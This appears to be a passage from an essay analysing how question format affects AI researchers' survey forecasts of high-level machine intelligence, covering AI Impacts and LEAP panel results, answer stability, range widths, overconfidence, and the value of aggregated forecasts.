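The gap between the two question formats was 20 percentage points in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, even though the median date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2056 to 2043. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent asked for a year put an even chance 40 years away, while the median respondent asked about 40 years gave only a 30% chance. In 2023, the median date was 20 years away, and people asked about 20 years again gave 30%. AI Impacts had also found later forecasts in the fixed-years format when it tested most of its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Because the effect also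 appears among non-specialists and stayed the same size while experts' opinions changed, it looks like a bias in the questions.

But a uniform bias would lower the answers for other milestones by about as much, and the 2016 medians don't fit that pattern. The last column of the table below shows how far the fixed-years answer falls below 50% at the date by which the other group gave a 50% chance.

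| Milestone in 2016 | Years until a 50% chance | Probability given for that date | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 15 narrow tasks (average) | 10 | 42% | 8 points |
| Translate a newly found language | 20 | 50% | 0 points |
| HLMI | 40 | 30% | 20 points |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 40% | 10 points |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% | 40 points |

The 15 tasks are all those whose median even-chance date is exactly ten years away. Some of these comparisons rest on fewer than 20 people in each format, so the individual rows are unreliable. Still, the shortfall is generally small for near and concrete milestones and larger for remote ones. This pattern fits imprecise or constructed beliefs better, because a vague idea of the distant future leaves more room for the question to affect the answer. Familiarity with the work doesn't seem to help, since the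 largest shortfall is for the respondents' own profession.

Vague beliefs and a shared bias together explain these results better than either does alone. Most researchers probably have a loose sense of how far away HLMI is, which they update when AI improves, and each question format skews the numbers they give in a different way.

### Asking the same people again

Repeated surveys could show how loose that sense is, but the published results reveal little about individuals. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and the group's even-chance date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in such a small group, so it may be noise. Even an unchanged date would have been compatible with large changes of mind, because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

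The LEAP panel measured how much individuals changed their answers, though for a rating of AI's impact rather than a date. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 74% of panelists were within one level of their earlier rating after nine months. That is strong evidence of stable views only if panelists' ratings differed widely to begin with. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.6 levels, 74% would have stayed within one level even if everyone had forgotten their first answer and drawn a new one at random from the same curve. If the standard deviation was 1, only 52% would have stayed that close by chance, and the actual figure would imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the two ratings.

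The panel's opinions also moved in a consistent direction. The average expert rating rose by 0.20 levels and the average superforecaster rating by 0.39. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. So some of the movement was probably a response to events rather than noise.

Each study kept its question format the same between rounds. A person who works out an answer the same way each time can give the same answer twice without having held that view in between. Consistent answers over time in one format therefore can't show that the format makes no difference.

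### What the gap implies for the width of a range

The aggregate HLMI dates from the two question formats are 17 years apart, more than a third of the 45 years between the median 10% and 90% answers in the fixed-probabilities format. Those 45 years partly reflect disagreement among researchers, but they can stand in for the range of one fairly uncertain person.

Suppose this person would give a 45-year range in either format, with the centres 17 years apart, and has no reason to trust one format more. Mixing the two forecasts equally produces a wider one. The identity that separates uncertainty from disagreement applies here too, with two answers from one person in place of answers from two people:

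variance of the mixture = variance within each format + variance between formats

Each centre is 8.5 years from the midpoint, so the variance between formats is 8.5², or about 72. For bell-shaped forecasts, the mixture has these ranges:

| 10–90% range in each format | Variance within | Variance between | Range of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 34 | 72 | 27 years |
| 45 years | 308 | 72 | 50 years |
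| 100 years | 1,522 | 72 | 102 years |

Allowing for the question format nearly doubles a confident person's range but adds only five years to the 45-year range. These figures are rough because the real curves are lopsided and the fixed-years answers look stretched rather than shifted.

Whether a person should widen a range in this way depends on why the formats give different answers. If one format is biased by a known amount, correcting the bias is better than adding uncertainty. If the person's belief is imprecise, the mixture makes it look more exact than it is, turning "somewhere between 30% and 50%" into "40%". Reporting both curves would represent the belief more faithfully.

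A wide range can still be overconfident, because how wide it should be depends on how hard the question is. Someone who gives a 45-year range for when an unfamiliar medieval church was built, and claims to be 80% sure, is probably overconfident, but the same range would be too cautious for a concrete office block. Nobody knows how predictable the arrival of HLMI is, so we can't tell from width alone whether a 45-year range is too narrow.

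If the question format moves a person's stated range, that does not by itself show that the person is overconfident. Suppose the person's true uncertainty is bell-shaped and matches an 80% range 45 years wide, but the format shifts the stated range 8.5 years off centre. The stated range would still contain the outcome about 75% of the time, not far below the intended 80%. If the true uncertainty were a fifth smaller, the shifted range would contain the outcome 83% of the time, so the person would be slightly underconfident.

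A shift in dates between the two question formats can prove that someone who gives narrow ranges is overconfident. Two 15-year ranges with centres 17 years apart don't overlap, so at most one can contain the outcome, and a person who claims to be 80% sure of each must be overconfident about at least one. At least one in seven respondents in the fixed-probabilities format gave a range of 15 years or less, but nobody knows how far each person's dates would have moved in the other format. If the other format doubles the dates, a range of 5 to 15 years becomes 10 to 30, and the two overlap. Only people whose 90% year is less than twice as far away as their 10% year would then give ranges that don't overlap.

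### Using the forecasts anyway

The gap shows only that the question affects the answers of at least 15% of respondents. It doesn't show that researchers have no consistent picture of the future, or that the surveys are useful only as a record of what people in the field say, as a sceptic could argue. The answers also changed between 2022 and 2023 after real progress in AI, which would be hard to explain if they didn't reflect researchers' beliefs at all.

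Adamczewski accepts that one could call expert opinion unstable but considers this "a rather philosophical point". He thinks the practical question is whether to combine the answers, and that an analyst must do so to get useful results. He adds that science often combines things that are only partly alike. This is a fair defence of having a single summary, but the average of the answers to two question formats isn't necessarily closer to what researchers believe than the answers to either one. Averaging reduces bias if one format gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late, but if both are too late, the average will be too. And if researchers' beliefs are imprecise, no date between 2040 and 2057 represents them better than the others.

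Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the aggregate ones. They also point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when most of them are poor. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error shared by everyone given the same question format, which is why averaging over 800 people in each group still left the two dates 17 years apart.

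In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates, but still thinks they are worth collecting. Governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The researchers' uncertainty is also informative, because it contradicts the common assumption that people who work in AI are confident it will be safe.

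The surveys are more reliable for answering broad questions than for giving exact dates. Whether AI Impacts asked for years or probabilities, the median respondent gave HLMI at least an even chance of arriving within 40 years. But the published 10% chance by 2027 does depend on the question format. Among people who gave years, the median date for a 10% chance was 2028, while among people who gave probabilities, the median chance was still only 10% by 2033. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare could reach different conclusions from those two answers.
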